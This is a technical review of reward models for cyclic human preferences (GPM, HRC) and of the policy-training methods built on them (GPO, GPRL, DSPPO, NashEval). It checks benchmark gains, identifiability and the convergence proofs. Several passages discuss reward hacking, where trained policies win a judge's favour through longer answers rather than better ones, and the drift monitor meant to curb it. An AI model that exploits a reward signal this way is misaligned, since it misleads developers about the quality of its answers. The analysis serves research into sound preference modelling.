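GPM's headline result is an improvement over Bradley-Terry of 7.44 points with Gemma and 1.34 points with Llama. These figures use the best of four embedding sizes, chosen by its score on the same benchmark. The average improvement across the four sizes is 6.2 points with Gemma and 1.1 with Llama.

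Most of the Gemma improvement disappeared in the rerun. With two numbers per response, GPM's lead over Bradley-Terry fell from 5.5 points to 1.2, almost entirely because Bradley-Terry did better. The change was largest in the Chat section, where Bradley-Terry rose from 67.3% to 81.6%, above the 79.6% that the best GPM scored there in the original paper. The 7.44-point figure therefore reflects a weak baseline more than an advantage of embeddings.

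On RewardBench 2, GPM did no better overall than Bradley-Terry. It scored higher in one of four comparisons and lower in three, averaging 0.1 points lower. HRC scored higher than Bradley-Terry in all four, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, and by 1.4 to 2.4 points on RewardBench. This is the most consistent evidence in favour of any of these models, but it comes from only four model configurations, with no repeated runs reported.

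#### How much one point means

The number of prompts also limits the precision of the results. Judging from the reported percentages, RewardBench 2's six sections have between 102 and 495 prompts each, and the average weights the sections equally. If two models disagree on 10% of the prompts in each section, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.9 points. HRC leads the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama, and differences of this size could easily come from the choice of prompts.

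Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties section, where prompts have several correct answers. A model should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect ones without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. With Llama, HRC got 76 of the section's 102 prompts right (74.51%) and Bradley-Terry got 75 (73.53%). With Gemma, HRC got two more prompts right than Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues describe this as empirical validation that HRC handles preferences without a strict order, but a difference of one or two prompts is too small to support that conclusion.

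#### Independent checks and newer models

The rerun is a useful check of GPM because a different group carried it out. It is not fully independent, since Huang and colleagues built on GPM's official code and were proposing a competing model. Umer and colleagues also trained GPMs, to provide rewards for training a language model. They used three blocks because they found that more did not help on the Skywork data. This fits the original results, in which three blocks worked best with Gemma and a fourth block added only 0.04 points with Llama.

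All three groups started from Gemma-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, language models that are now about two years old. Zhang and colleagues also list training settings for the larger Gemma-2-9B-it, but their RewardBench results do not include it. So these experiments cannot show how much embeddings would help with a current language model.

The gains are smaller with Llama partly because there were fewer errors left to correct. In the rerun, GPM with two numbers per response removed 6% of Bradley-Terry's errors with Gemma and 7% with Llama, while HRC with three numbers removed 12% and 14%. On RewardBench 2, however, GPM's small advantage with Gemma disappeared with Llama. Two language models from different families are too few to show whether the advantage shrinks or grows as language models improve.

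### Why the benchmarks cannot show that a model has learned cycles

RewardBench has one pair of responses per question, so it cannot contain a cycle. A scalar reward of 1 for every better response and 0 for every worse one would rank every pair correctly.

RewardBench 2 has more responses per prompt, but the labels still come from a ranking. If one of four responses is correct, a reward model only has to give that response the highest reward. It would solve the Ties section by giving all correct answers the same reward and the incorrect answers a lower one. A cycle among the incorrect answers doesn't affect whether the correct one wins, and a cycle that includes the correct answer would be a mistake.

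This is because the benchmarks' creators chose questions with a clear best answer so that they could mark a model right or wrong. That choice leaves out comparisons where people disagree or apply several criteria, which are the most likely to produce cycles. Pukdee and colleagues' result on independent generators also implies that a Bradley-Terry model fits the labels exactly if the creators pair good answers from one source with independently chosen bad answers from another.

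The benchmarks can still show whether an embedding makes ordinary predictions worse. HRC and GPM pass this check, apart from small drops for GPM on RewardBench 2. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, although more accurate probabilities are one of the main reasons to use an embedding. To test the probabilities, a developer needs to measure the loss on repeated votes.

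Neither paper reports how many cycles the trained models predict, though counting them requires no new data. RewardBench 2 has four responses to most prompts, which form four triples. A trained GPM or HRC predicts a preference for every pair, so one can check each triple for a cycle. The count would show whether the models' ability to represent cycles affects their predictions. If they predict almost none, representing cycles cannot be the direct cause of their higher accuracy.

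### Other explanations for the gains

If modelling cycles can't directly help on these benchmarks, the improvements over Bradley-Terry must have another cause. At least four explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply.

Bradley-Terry had the same temperature as GPM, 0.1, only in the rerun. The rerun's optimiser, AdamW, takes steps whose size depends little on the scale of the gradient, so dividing the preference score by 0.1 makes each step change it about ten times as much. This may be one reason Bradley-Terry did better with Gemma in the rerun, but Bradley-Terry did not improve with Llama.

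Unit-length vectors bound the scores, which prevents extreme predictions and might make training more stable. This is unlikely to explain the GPM's advantage over Bradley-Terry with Gemma. In the original paper's ablations, GPMs with neither unit length nor a gate did as well on average as those with both, about six points ahead of Bradley-Terry. The gain was smaller with Llama, where Bradley-Terry averaged 90.6%, GPMs without the two features 91.1%, and GPMs with both 91.7%. The gate and unit length may account for about half of that gain.

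**Extra outputs.** An embedding can use its extra outputs to adapt to the prompt without representing cycles. Suppose the second coordinate of each block depends only on the prompt, and call it c. The score is then

s(a over b) = sum over blocks of c × (r(a) − r(b))

where r is the block's first coordinate. For any one prompt, this is an ordinary reward difference. Across prompts, though, the weights can change, so the model might emphasise caution for a medical question and originality for a poem. This could improve accuracy on a varied benchmark even if all preferences are additive. It cannot explain gains with a single block, where a positive c changes the size of the scores but not the predicted winner.

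**Preferences that are transitive but not additive.** An embedding can avoid errors like Bradley-Terry's reversed ranking of D and E, so it may be more accurate even if people's preferences contain no cycles. This would be an advantage of its greater expressiveness, but not evidence that the cyclic part matters.

With HRC, a developer can also remove the cyclic term from a trained model and test the reward alone. If the accuracy hardly changes, the cyclic term was useful mainly during training, or not at all. The developer should first recentre the embeddings for each prompt, because HRC's cyclic term can contain part of the ranking. If a benchmark has only two responses per prompt, the developer needs to sample more to estimate their mean embedding.

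Both papers also leave out a comparison with a trained pair classifier. That comparison would show how much accuracy an embedding loses by processing each response separately, which matters to a developer who has enough compute to run a model on every pair.

### Do the blocks correspond to qualities?

GPM learns from total scores, and the same total can come from very different contributions by its blocks, so the blocks may not capture the separate qualities that Zhang and colleagues and Umer and colleagues suggest. If they did, a developer could use them to explain why the model predicts that people will prefer one response to another.

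Consider a two-block model with equal weights and these embeddings for the first two responses of the running example:

A = (0.775, 0, 0.632, 0), B = (0, 0.775, 0, −0.632)

The first block contributes 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.60, and the second contributes 0.632 × (−0.632) = −0.40. They sum to a raw score of 0.20, and dividing by the temperature of 0.1 gives the correct preference score of 2. If the first block stood for accuracy and the second for tone, a developer would conclude that A is more accurate but B has the better tone.

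Now mix the two blocks. The new first block is the sum of the old blocks divided by √2, and the new second block is their difference divided by √2:

A = (0.995, 0, 0.101, 0), B = (0, 0.101, 0, 0.995)

Each block now contributes 0.10, so A appears slightly better on both qualities. The raw score is still 0.20, and both vectors still have length 1. The same mixing preserves the score of every other pair under every prompt that weights the blocks equally. A developer can apply it to the weights of a trained embedding head and get a model that makes identical predictions, so no one can tell which version has the "right" blocks by testing the predictions.

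#### How many transformations leave the scores unchanged

Suppose a matrix M transforms every embedding v into Mv. Without block weights, all scores stay the same if

MᵀRM = R

where R is the block-diagonal matrix that defines the score. For k blocks, matrices that satisfy this equation form a family with k(2k + 1) free parameters. Requiring unit length reduces the number to k², because M must then also preserve the length of every vector.

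Distinct weights reduce it further. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix that holds each block's weight twice. An M that preserves lengths now has to satisfy MᵀΛRM = ΛR, which means that M and ΛR give the same result in either order of multiplication. Applying ΛR twice multiplies each block by minus the square of its weight. M therefore cannot mix blocks with different positive weights, and all it can do is rotate each pair of coordinates by an angle of its own. That leaves k free parameters:

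| Blocks | Vectors of any length, equal weights | Unit length, equal weights | Unit length, distinct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 4 |

In the example, if the first block has a weight of 1.2 and the second 0.8, the original embeddings give a raw score of 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.40 and the mixed ones give 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, so mixing now changes the score. With weights of 1.02 and 0.98, however, the scores are 0.22 and 0.20, and the training data may not be precise enough to favour one version. Blocks with similar weights are therefore likely to differ between training runs.

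The gate helps distinguish the blocks because its weights vary with the prompt. A single transformation of the embedding head has to work for all prompts, so two blocks can be told apart if their weights differ clearly on some prompts. Versions of GPM with unit-length embeddings but no gate give every block the same weight on every prompt, so there is no basis for naming their blocks.

#### Testing an interpretation

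Distinct weights make the blocks better defined, but don't make each block correspond to a human concept. For example, accurate answers are often also more helpful, and nothing in training forces accuracy and helpfulness into separate blocks. Training can combine them in one block or spread each over several.

An interpretation such as "this block measures verbosity" makes predictions that a developer can test:

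1. Train the model with several random seeds and check whether each run has a matching block, allowing for rotations and a different order.
2. Compare each block's contributions with separate human ratings of verbosity, accuracy and other qualities on new prompts.
3. Lengthen responses without adding information and check that this block changes much more than the others.
4. Check that the gate raises the block's weight on prompts where people care more about length.

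A correlation between one block and verbosity is weak evidence that the block represents verbosity, since several blocks may correlate with it. Editing a response to change one quality is a stronger test, provided the edit does not also change tone or accuracy.

### A decisive test

To show that an embedding has learned cyclic human preferences, a test needs human votes on all three pairs in many triples of responses, and competing models that share the embedding's other advantages. It could begin with 1,000 prompts, three responses to each, and about 20 votes on each pair, for a total of about 60,000 votes. The researchers would randomise the side on which each response appears and record who cast each vote.

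They would then select the 50 triples with the clearest apparent cycles and 50 that appear transitive, and collect 300 new votes on each pair. The new votes should show which triples really cycle, since some of the cycles in the first round will be due to chance. Three hundred votes are enough to detect a preference as weak as the 57% for C over A in the running example. The 90,000 new votes would bring the total to 150,000, nearly twice the number of comparisons in Skywork-Reward.

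Some raters should also rank all three responses, given the limits of pairwise votes that Raheja and Pochhi describe. These rankings would help show whether a cycle comes from disagreement between people. They aren't needed to test predictions of pooled votes, but they matter for saying whose preferences the model has learned.

#### Holding out one link

One part of the test trains each model on two links of a triple and asks it to predict the third. The running example shows why researchers have to score the result carefully. A Bradley-Terry model that fits two links exactly gives these predictions for the missing one:

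| Held-out link | True probability | Bradley-Terry prediction | Bradley-Terry loss | Loss when predicting 50% | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 21% | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| B over C | 73% | 9% | 1.78 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| C over A | 57% | 5% | 1.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

An embedding that predicts a tie on the held-out link would do far better than Bradley-Terry without having learned the cycle. To show that it has learned the cycle, an embedding must also do better than a constant prediction of 50%. Researchers should hold out each link in turn, because knowing exactly how often C is preferred to A reduces the loss by only about 0.01, while knowing how often A is preferred to B reduces it by 0.33.

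The test must include transitive triples as well as cyclic ones. Otherwise, a model could succeed by predicting a cycle for every triple, as it could on the artificial datasets. With both kinds, the model has to use the text of the responses to tell which triples form cycles.

Another part of the test should hold out whole prompts, so that the models have seen none of the three responses. This part is harder and closer to how developers use reward models. A model may complete a triple of responses it has seen and still fail to predict any cycles among new ones.

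#### Matched baselines

All models should start from the same language model and use the same training votes, temperature and tuning budget. Each of the following baselines tests a different explanation for an embedding's advantage:

| Baseline | What an embedding's advantage over it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with the same temperature and bounded rewards | The gain comes only from the scale or limits of the scores |
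| Several rewards with weights that depend on the prompt | The gain comes only from extra outputs that adapt to the prompt |
| A transitive model that is not additive | The gain comes only from relaxing additivity |

The last of these could use the score

s(a over b) = g(a, b) × (r(a) − r(b))

where g is always positive and does not change when the responses swap places. The sign depends only on the rewards, so the model cannot predict a cycle, but the size of the score can vary from pair to pair. It can represent D, E and F exactly with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and values of g equal to 0.20 for D and E, 0.10 for D and F, and 2.94 for E and F. If an embedding did no better than this model on confirmed cycles, there would be no evidence that its ability to represent them had helped.

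Researchers should also test a pair classifier, showing it each pair of responses in both orders. If the classifier predicts the cycles and the embedding does not, the responses contain enough information, and the embedding probably fails because it processes each response separately or has too few blocks. If neither succeeds, the cycles may be too rare or too irregular to learn from this amount of data.

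The researchers should train each model at least five times with different random seeds and choose the number of blocks using separate validation prompts. They should report the loss on confirmed cycles separately from the loss on transitive triples, because an average over all triples could hide a real improvement. If 5% of triples resembled the running example and Bradley-Terry fitted the rest perfectly, an embedding with the correct scores would reduce the average loss by only 0.006 per vote.

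## Choosing a response or training a policy with the scores

With a scalar reward, a developer can sample several responses and return the one with the highest reward. If the preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response. In the running example, whichever response the developer returns, a majority prefers another one. The developer still needs a rule for choosing which response to return, and a rule for deciding which responses to make more likely in training.

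### Picking from a cycle

The simplest rule picks the response with the highest average score against all the candidates. As in HodgeRank, the averages are 0.57 for A, −0.33 for B and −0.23 for C. The rule therefore picks A, although 57% of people prefer C to A.

Another rule draws the response at random from a von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over responses that no response or other distribution beats on average. Economists call it a maximal lottery. It is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each pick a response, and the preference score is the first player's gain and the second's loss. By the minimax theorem, every table of scores has at least one von Neumann winner.

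In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the score between the other two. A therefore gets 1, B gets 0.3 and C gets 2. Dividing by their sum of 3.3 gives 30%, 9% and 61%. A's average score against this mixture is 2 × 0.09 − 0.3 × 0.61 ≈ 0, and B and C also average zero. C has the largest weight, despite its low average score against A and B, because it is the only response that beats A.

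If the game uses win probabilities instead of log-odds, the weights become 34% for A, 11% for B and 55% for C. The difference is small here, but the log-odds mixture guarantees only that no response has a positive average score against it. B still wins 52% of the votes against that mixture.

The average score and the win rate conflict more when one comparison is very lopsided. Suppose a response beats one competitor 99% of the time and each of four others only 30% of the time. Its average score is 0.24, which suggests it is better than the group, but it wins only 44% of its comparisons. Overconfidence also distorts the average score more than the win rate, because moving a prediction from 99% to 99.99% doubles the score but barely changes the probability.

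The rules also disagree when there is no cycle, as the transitive responses D, E and F show:

| Rule | Running example | D, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | A | E |
| Highest average win probability | A | E |
| Smallest loss in the worst comparison | A | D |
| Von Neumann winner, using scores | A 30%, B 9%, C 61% | D |

The averages wrongly rank E above D, as Bradley-Terry does. Ma and colleagues point out that if one response beats every other, a von Neumann winner puts all its weight on that response.

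The averages also depend on how many copies of a response the sample contains, which matters because language models often produce near-duplicates. With four copies of C, B has the highest average score, at 0.33 against 0.13 for A, but the von Neumann winner still assigns the copies a combined probability of 61%.

The case for randomising is weaker when only one user will read the answer. The von Neumann winner based on win probabilities ties with A, so people have no reason to prefer it to a system that always returns A. Its advantage is that no other system can beat it more than half the time, whereas a system that always returns C would beat A 57% of the time. A developer who wants a single predictable answer could reasonably return A, which has the smallest worst-case loss.

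### The average score is a reward that shifts with the policy

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. Many training methods score a response by comparing it with other responses from the same policy and averaging the results. With an embedding model, as with HRC's cyclic term, linearity makes this average equal to the response's score against m, the mean embedding of the policy's responses to the prompt:

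average of s(a over b) = sum over blocks of λ × (a1·m2 − a2·m1)

The average depends on the policy only through m. Once m is fixed, the formula gives each response a scalar reward.

The running example has the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (−0.5, −0.3). If the policy produces all three equally often, m is (0.17, 0.57), and the formula gives averages of 0.57 for A, −0.33 for B and −0.23 for C. If the policy produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, m is (−0.3, −0.04), and the averages become −0.04 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.07 for C. B moves from last to first because it beats C, which the policy now produces most often.

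With Bradley-Terry rewards, changing the policy can't change the order of the responses' average scores. A response's average score against the policy's own responses is its reward minus the policy's mean reward, so changing the policy shifts every average by the same amount. When training uses only these averages, an embedding can represent a cycle only through changes in the reward as the policy changes. If responses are compared with a fixed model's responses instead, the algorithm optimises a fixed scalar reward, however cyclic the preferences are.

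In a balanced cycle, the average scores don't distinguish between the responses. The vectors X, Y and Z, which are 120° apart, have a mean of zero, so a policy that produces them equally often gives each an average score of zero. The mixture of 30% A, 9% B and 61% C also has a mean embedding of zero, so each of these responses has an average score of zero against it. Any mixture with a mean of zero in every block is a von Neumann winner, because no response can have a positive average score against it.

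### General Preference Optimization

General Preference Optimization (GPO) is the training method that Zhang and colleagues propose for use with GPM. It maximises the policy's average preference score against an opponent, minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. In practice, it runs in iterations:

1. The current policy writes K responses to each prompt.
2. The preference model scores every pair, and each response y gets its average score ŝ(y) against all K.
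3. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of [ log(π(y)/πt(y)) − ŝ(y)/β ]², where π(y) is the new probability of y and πt(y) is its probability under the current policy.

If β is 1, the target probability for a response with an average score of 0.57 is e^0.57 = 1.76 times its previous probability. The full loss also includes a normalising term that makes the new probabilities sum to one, but Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. This is a reasonable approximation for small steps because the scores average to zero under the current policy.

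The loss compares the policy with its previous version, not with the model that training started from, so several iterations can move the policy much further from the original model than one would.

#### What three updates do to the running example

Without the approximation, each iteration would be a multiplicative-weights update, a standard method for solving games:

πt+1(y) = πt(y) × e^(ŝ(y)/β) / Z

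Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, the updates give

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one update | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| After two | 71% | 9% | 21% |
| After three | 75% | 2% | 22% |
| Von Neumann winner | 30% | 9% | 61% |

The policy first moves towards A. Once B is rare, A's advantage disappears, and C starts to gain because it beats A. When C becomes common, B recovers, and the policy keeps circling.

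The policy also moves further from the von Neumann winner, with the KL divergence from the winner to the policy rising from 0.22 to 0.45 over the three updates. An exact update changes this divergence by log Z − m/β, where m is the von Neumann winner's average score against the policy. In this example m is zero because all three responses tie with the von Neumann winner. Log Z is never negative, because the policy's average score against itself is zero and the exponential curves upwards, so an exact update cannot reduce the divergence here.

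#### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about the average of the policies from all T iterations. If scores are bounded and β grows in proportion to √T, the largest average score any opponent can get against this average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem assumes each update reaches its target exactly.

The proof in the paper's appendix contains a mistake in a rescaling step. Scores lie between −ρ and ρ, and the proof converts each score s to s/(2ρ) + 1/2, which lies between 0 and 1. A lower bound of 1/2 minus a small error should convert back to −2ρ times that error. The paper instead gives −ρ/2 minus the error, which would leave a gap of ρ/2 even as the error shrinks to zero. The correct conversion has no −ρ/2 term, and the theorem holds.

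The guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one developers normally use. Zhang and colleagues also drop the normalising term on the grounds that late policies are close to equilibrium, but the running example shows that this isn't always true. The theorem is also of little use for short runs, because its bound grows with the negative log-probability of the response that an opponent might use, which can easily reach 200 for a few hundred tokens. The experiments used three iterations, and at that value the bound would become informative only after thousands.

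### GPM wins more often with longer answers

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPO and with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), an earlier method that uses average win probabilities in a similar loop. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4-Turbo. The raw win rate counts how often the policy wins. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers. The table gives the results after three iterations, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and the Bradley-Terry (BT) figure first in each pair:

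| Training method | Size of preference model | Length-controlled win rate, BT and GPM | Raw win rate, BT and GPM | Average length, BT and GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 2 billion | 40.0%, 36.1% | 42.1%, 45.6% | 2,136, 2,498 |
| GPO | 2 billion | 42.2%, 37.7% | 44.2%, 48.3% | 2,151, 2,582 |
| SPPO | 8 billion | 42.6%, 39.5% | 40.9%, 41.6% | 1,948, 2,385 |
| GPO | 8 billion | 40.4%, 39.0% | 38.6%, 41.5% | 1,969, 3,249 |

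GPM raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled rate in all four settings. The pattern was the same when GPT-4o-mini judged the third iteration. Zhang and colleagues label the response lengths as tokens, but the lengths are probably in characters, the unit AlpacaEval normally reports.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM better captures the value of comprehensive answers, so training produces more of them. That may be partly why responses get longer, but the results are also consistent with a preference for length itself. With SPPO and the larger preference models, the GPM policy's responses had an average length of 1,861 after one iteration, and the Bradley-Terry policy's averaged 1,868 after two. The Bradley-Terry policy had the higher win rate, both raw (37% to 31%) and length-controlled (40% to 33%). The comparison isn't even, because the Bradley-Terry policy had trained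 for an extra iteration, but it shows that the GPM policy reached about the same length with less improvement.

MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten in two-turn conversations, also provides little support for GPM. After three iterations of GPO with the larger GPM, the score was 7.54, compared with 8.26 for Bradley-Terry and 8.03 before training. This GPM run also produced the longest AlpacaEval responses.

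Zhang and colleagues' claim that GPO consistently outperforms SPPO holds for the smaller preference models. After three iterations with the larger ones, however, SPPO has higher raw and length-controlled win rates for both Bradley-Terry and GPM.

They also tried a length-normalised version of GPO, which divides the change in a response's log-probability by its length. They report one iteration with the smaller preference models, judged by GPT-4o-mini:

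| Method and preference model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO, Bradley-Terry | 53.2% | 49.9% | 1,929 |
| GPO, GPM | 55.7% | 57.1% | 2,102 |
| Length-normalised GPO, Bradley-Terry | 45.5% | 43.4% | 1,951 |
| Length-normalised GPO, GPM | 45.6% | 48.3% | 2,112 |

Zhang and colleagues say their results with the variant suggest that length normalisation can help, but the variant did worse than ordinary GPO and did not shorten the responses. The formula helps explain this. It divides a response's log-probability change by its length and matches the result to a target, so the total change must grow with length. A long response with a positive average score gets a larger increase in log-probability than a short one with the same score. Correcting a bias towards length would require changing the scores.

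### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer and colleagues also use GPM in General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), but GPRL samples new responses at every step, while GPO trains on one batch of responses before collecting the next. GPRL builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to a prompt and calculates an advantage for each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

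GPRL calculates a separate advantage for each block by averaging a response's block scores against the rest of the group and dividing by the standard deviation of those averages. It then adds up these advantages, weighted by block. Dividing block by block prevents a block with large scores from dominating the total. Umer and colleagues intend this to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting one feature, such as length, without giving better answers.

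They prove that a policy that improves in one block and gets worse in the others receives a lower total advantage if its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. But this is true of any weighted sum, including a sum of ordinary rewards for separate qualities, so the proof does not show that the blocks detect reward hacking.

#### The drift monitor

GPRL also tracks each block's share of the variance in the average scores. If the KL divergence between the current and initial shares exceeds 0.2, GPRL lowers the weights of blocks whose share has grown, raises the others and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose three blocks start with equal shares and weights of 1, then the first block's share grows to 70% and the others fall to 15% each. The divergence is then 0.28, and the first correction lowers the first block's weight to 0.56 and raises the other two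 to 1.22.

#### Results and ablations

Umer and colleagues also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it on UltraFeedback prompts for three epochs, with eight responses per prompt and a three-block GPM. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPRL reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% and a raw win rate of 48.33%, compared with 41.92% and 40.51% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward. GPRL's responses averaged 1,600 in length, against 1,893 for GRPO's. Zhang and colleagues reported almost the same raw win rate, 48.25%, for GPO with the smaller GPM, so GPRL's large lead over GPO in the length-controlled rate comes from winning about as often with much shorter answers.

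The ablations show which parts of the method contributed, using the larger preference models and three epochs:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GPRL, three blocks | 56.51% | 1,600 |
| One block | 44.21% | 1,738 |
| Two blocks | 51.86% | 1,671 |
| Six blocks | 55.74% | 1,648 |
| One normalisation for all blocks | 52.34% | 2,104 |
| No drift control | 52.84% | 1,742 |

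The version with one normalisation is close to GRPO with a scalar reward from GPM. Umer and colleagues list equal block weights in their settings, although their main text describes weights that depend on the prompt. With equal weights and one standard deviation for all blocks, the total advantage is the average GPM score divided by a constant, apart from corrections by the drift controller. This version beats the Bradley-Terry baseline by 10.4 points. Separate normalisation accounts for the other 4.2 points of the 14.6-point gain and for the shorter responses.

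The evidence for drift control is harder to interpret. Without it, the win rate was 55.92% after two epochs and fell to 47.82% by the fifth. With it, the rate stayed above 56% through the fifth epoch. Stopping the uncontrolled run after two epochs would have given nearly the same result as the full method, so drift control may be most useful when developers don't know when to stop training.

But the reported drift doesn't explain the improvement at three epochs. Without the controller, drift was only 0.11 at that point, below the 0.2 threshold that activates it. Raising the threshold to 0.4 still gave 55.62%, nearly three points better than no control. Drift could have exceeded 0.4 earlier and then fallen, or the runs could differ by a few points by chance. Umer and colleagues report one result per setting, so we can't rule out either explanation.

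#### Which baselines are comparable?

The AlpacaEval results for SPPO and GPO match those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal place, and the response lengths are also identical. The comparison with GPRL is therefore between runs from two projects, whose training setups may differ in ways that affect length. For instance, GPRL's training setup limited responses to 512 tokens.

The GRPO baseline is a better comparison because Umer and colleagues ran it themselves. However, they say it peaked before the third epoch but report its result after the third, close to when GPRL peaked. Their appendix also gives GRPO's win rate as 43.18% instead of 41.92%. A fairer test would choose the best epoch for each method using separate validation prompts.

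GPRL also had the highest scores on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPRL | GRPO with Bradley-Terry | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.33 | 7.69 | 8.12 |
| WildBench, score out of 100 | 37.98 | 35.41 | 37.05 |
| Arena-Hard v2, win rate | 1.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

The Arena-Hard v2 result is weak evidence, because 1.3% of 500 prompts is only six or seven wins. Starting from Gemma-2-9B-it, GPRL reached 74.31% on AlpacaEval, 1.9 points above a published result for SimPO, which needs no reward model during policy training.

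#### Two problems with separate normalisation

If two blocks have equal weights, mixing them leaves every preference prediction the same but can change the GPRL advantages. In the two-block example from the previous section, the blocks contribute 0.60 and −0.40 to A's score. For a group containing only A and B, dividing each contribution by its block's standard deviation gives A advantages of 1 and −1, which cancel, so the two responses tie. After mixing, each block contributes 0.10 and A's advantages are 1 and 1, which strongly favours A.

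Normalisation also magnifies tiny differences in a nearly balanced cycle. If the scores are 1.01 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for C over A, the average scores of A, B and C against the other two are 0.005, −0.005 and 0. Dividing by their standard deviation turns them into advantages of about 1.22, −1.22 and 0. The policy should barely change here, because producing the three responses equally often is almost a von Neumann winner. But GPRL pushes it towards A almost as strongly as in the running example, where A's advantage is 1.41. GRPO can also magnify small differences between scalar rewards, but the direction of the push doesn't reverse as the policy moves around a cycle.

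### A game that changes during training

Huang and colleagues use HRC's separate reward and cyclic terms in Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). The method is SPPO with a preference model that changes between iterations. In their main experiments, the score at iteration t is

(1 + 1/√t) × reward difference + (1 − 1/√t) × cyclic term

The first iteration doubles the reward difference and ignores the cyclic term. By the third, the reward difference is multiplied by 1.58 and the cyclic term by 0.42, and both multipliers approach 1 as training continues. Huang and colleagues want the policy to learn the overall ranking of responses before the finer cyclic preferences. They prove that the average policy still converges at a rate of 1/√T, because the changing scores approach the true ones quickly enough.

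Training for only three iterations can leave out much of the cycle. In the running example, C's score over A consists of a reward difference of −0.8 and a cyclic term of 1.1. At the third iteration, the combined score is −0.80, so the training signal favours A over C 69% of the time. The cycle doesn't return until iteration 41. With HRC's other exact solution, which has unevenly spaced embeddings, it returns at about iteration 30, so how the score is split between the two terms affects training.

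After three iterations with Gemma-2B-it as the preference model, Huang and colleagues report these win rates on Arena-Hard v0.1, a benchmark of difficult prompts:

| Preference model and training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.9% |
| GPM, SPPO | 42.1% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 46.8% |

More than half of the 5.9-point gain over Bradley-Terry therefore came from the schedule. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DSPPO raised HRC's length-controlled win rate from 43.00% to 44.75%. GPT-4o-mini was the judge for both figures, so they aren't comparable with GPRL's 56.51%.

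The gain may come partly from the larger reward differences, because they also make the early updates stronger. Training with an equally enlarged reward but no cyclic term would separate this effect from the benefit of adding the cyclic term gradually.

The schedule did not always help. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the preference model, HRC with ordinary SPPO scored 8.42 on MT-Bench after two iterations, while DSPPO scored 8.14. Huang and colleagues also used the Gemma-2B-it preference models to train the larger Gemma-2-9B-it. DSPPO with HRC reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.20%, compared with 48.79% for SPPO with Bradley-Terry and 38.38% before training.

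### Training with only a preference oracle

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, can train a policy on cyclic preferences without requiring any of these methods. It needs only a preference oracle, meaning any source that gives the probability that one response beats another. This can be an embedding, a pair classifier or a group of human raters. Zhang and colleagues summarise the goal as a policy whose win probability against its strongest opponent is as high as possible. Such a policy is a von Neumann winner based on win probabilities.

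Whether a method uses win probabilities or log-odds affects what data it can use. A developer can estimate a win probability from single votes by counting wins, but log-odds are infinite for a single vote, so GPO needs a model to supply finite scores. GPRL needs a model with blocks, and DSPPO needs one that separates a reward from a cyclic term.

Nash learning still takes less compute with an embedding than with a pair classifier, because the embedding model runs only once per response. But the mean-embedding formula no longer applies, because the logistic function makes win probabilities nonlinear in the embeddings. The developer has to calculate the probability for each pair before averaging.

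### Equilibrium rankings outside training

The same equilibrium can rank chat models or other agents without training them. Ma and colleagues use it in NashEval, which predicts a von Neumann winner for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. The agents with positive weight in that winner form the set of winners. A small penalty in the game makes the solution unique, and a statistical correction reduces errors when raters see only some of the possible comparisons.

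The first tests of NashEval used simulated voters. It performed about as well as the best Bradley-Terry baseline with one voter, whose preferences were transitive, and better with three or five voters, whose pooled preferences could be cyclic.

They then compared ten language models on 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, a benchmark for choosing a model for each prompt, and five driving agents in 256 simulated settings. Three external judges supplied the preferences. Each judge was internally transitive, so any cycles came from disagreement between them. The main measure was exploitability, the strongest opponent's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, where zero means that no opponent has an advantage:

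| Method | Exploitability, language models | Exploitability, driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Bradley-Terry with the statistical correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| Bradley-Terry without it | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One von Neumann winner for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

The improvement is clear for the driving agents but small for the language models. If there are no ties, an exploitability of 0.380 means the strongest opponent wins 69% of the time, compared with 70% for the uncorrected Bradley-Terry model. NashEval's predictions for language models are therefore far from an equilibrium.

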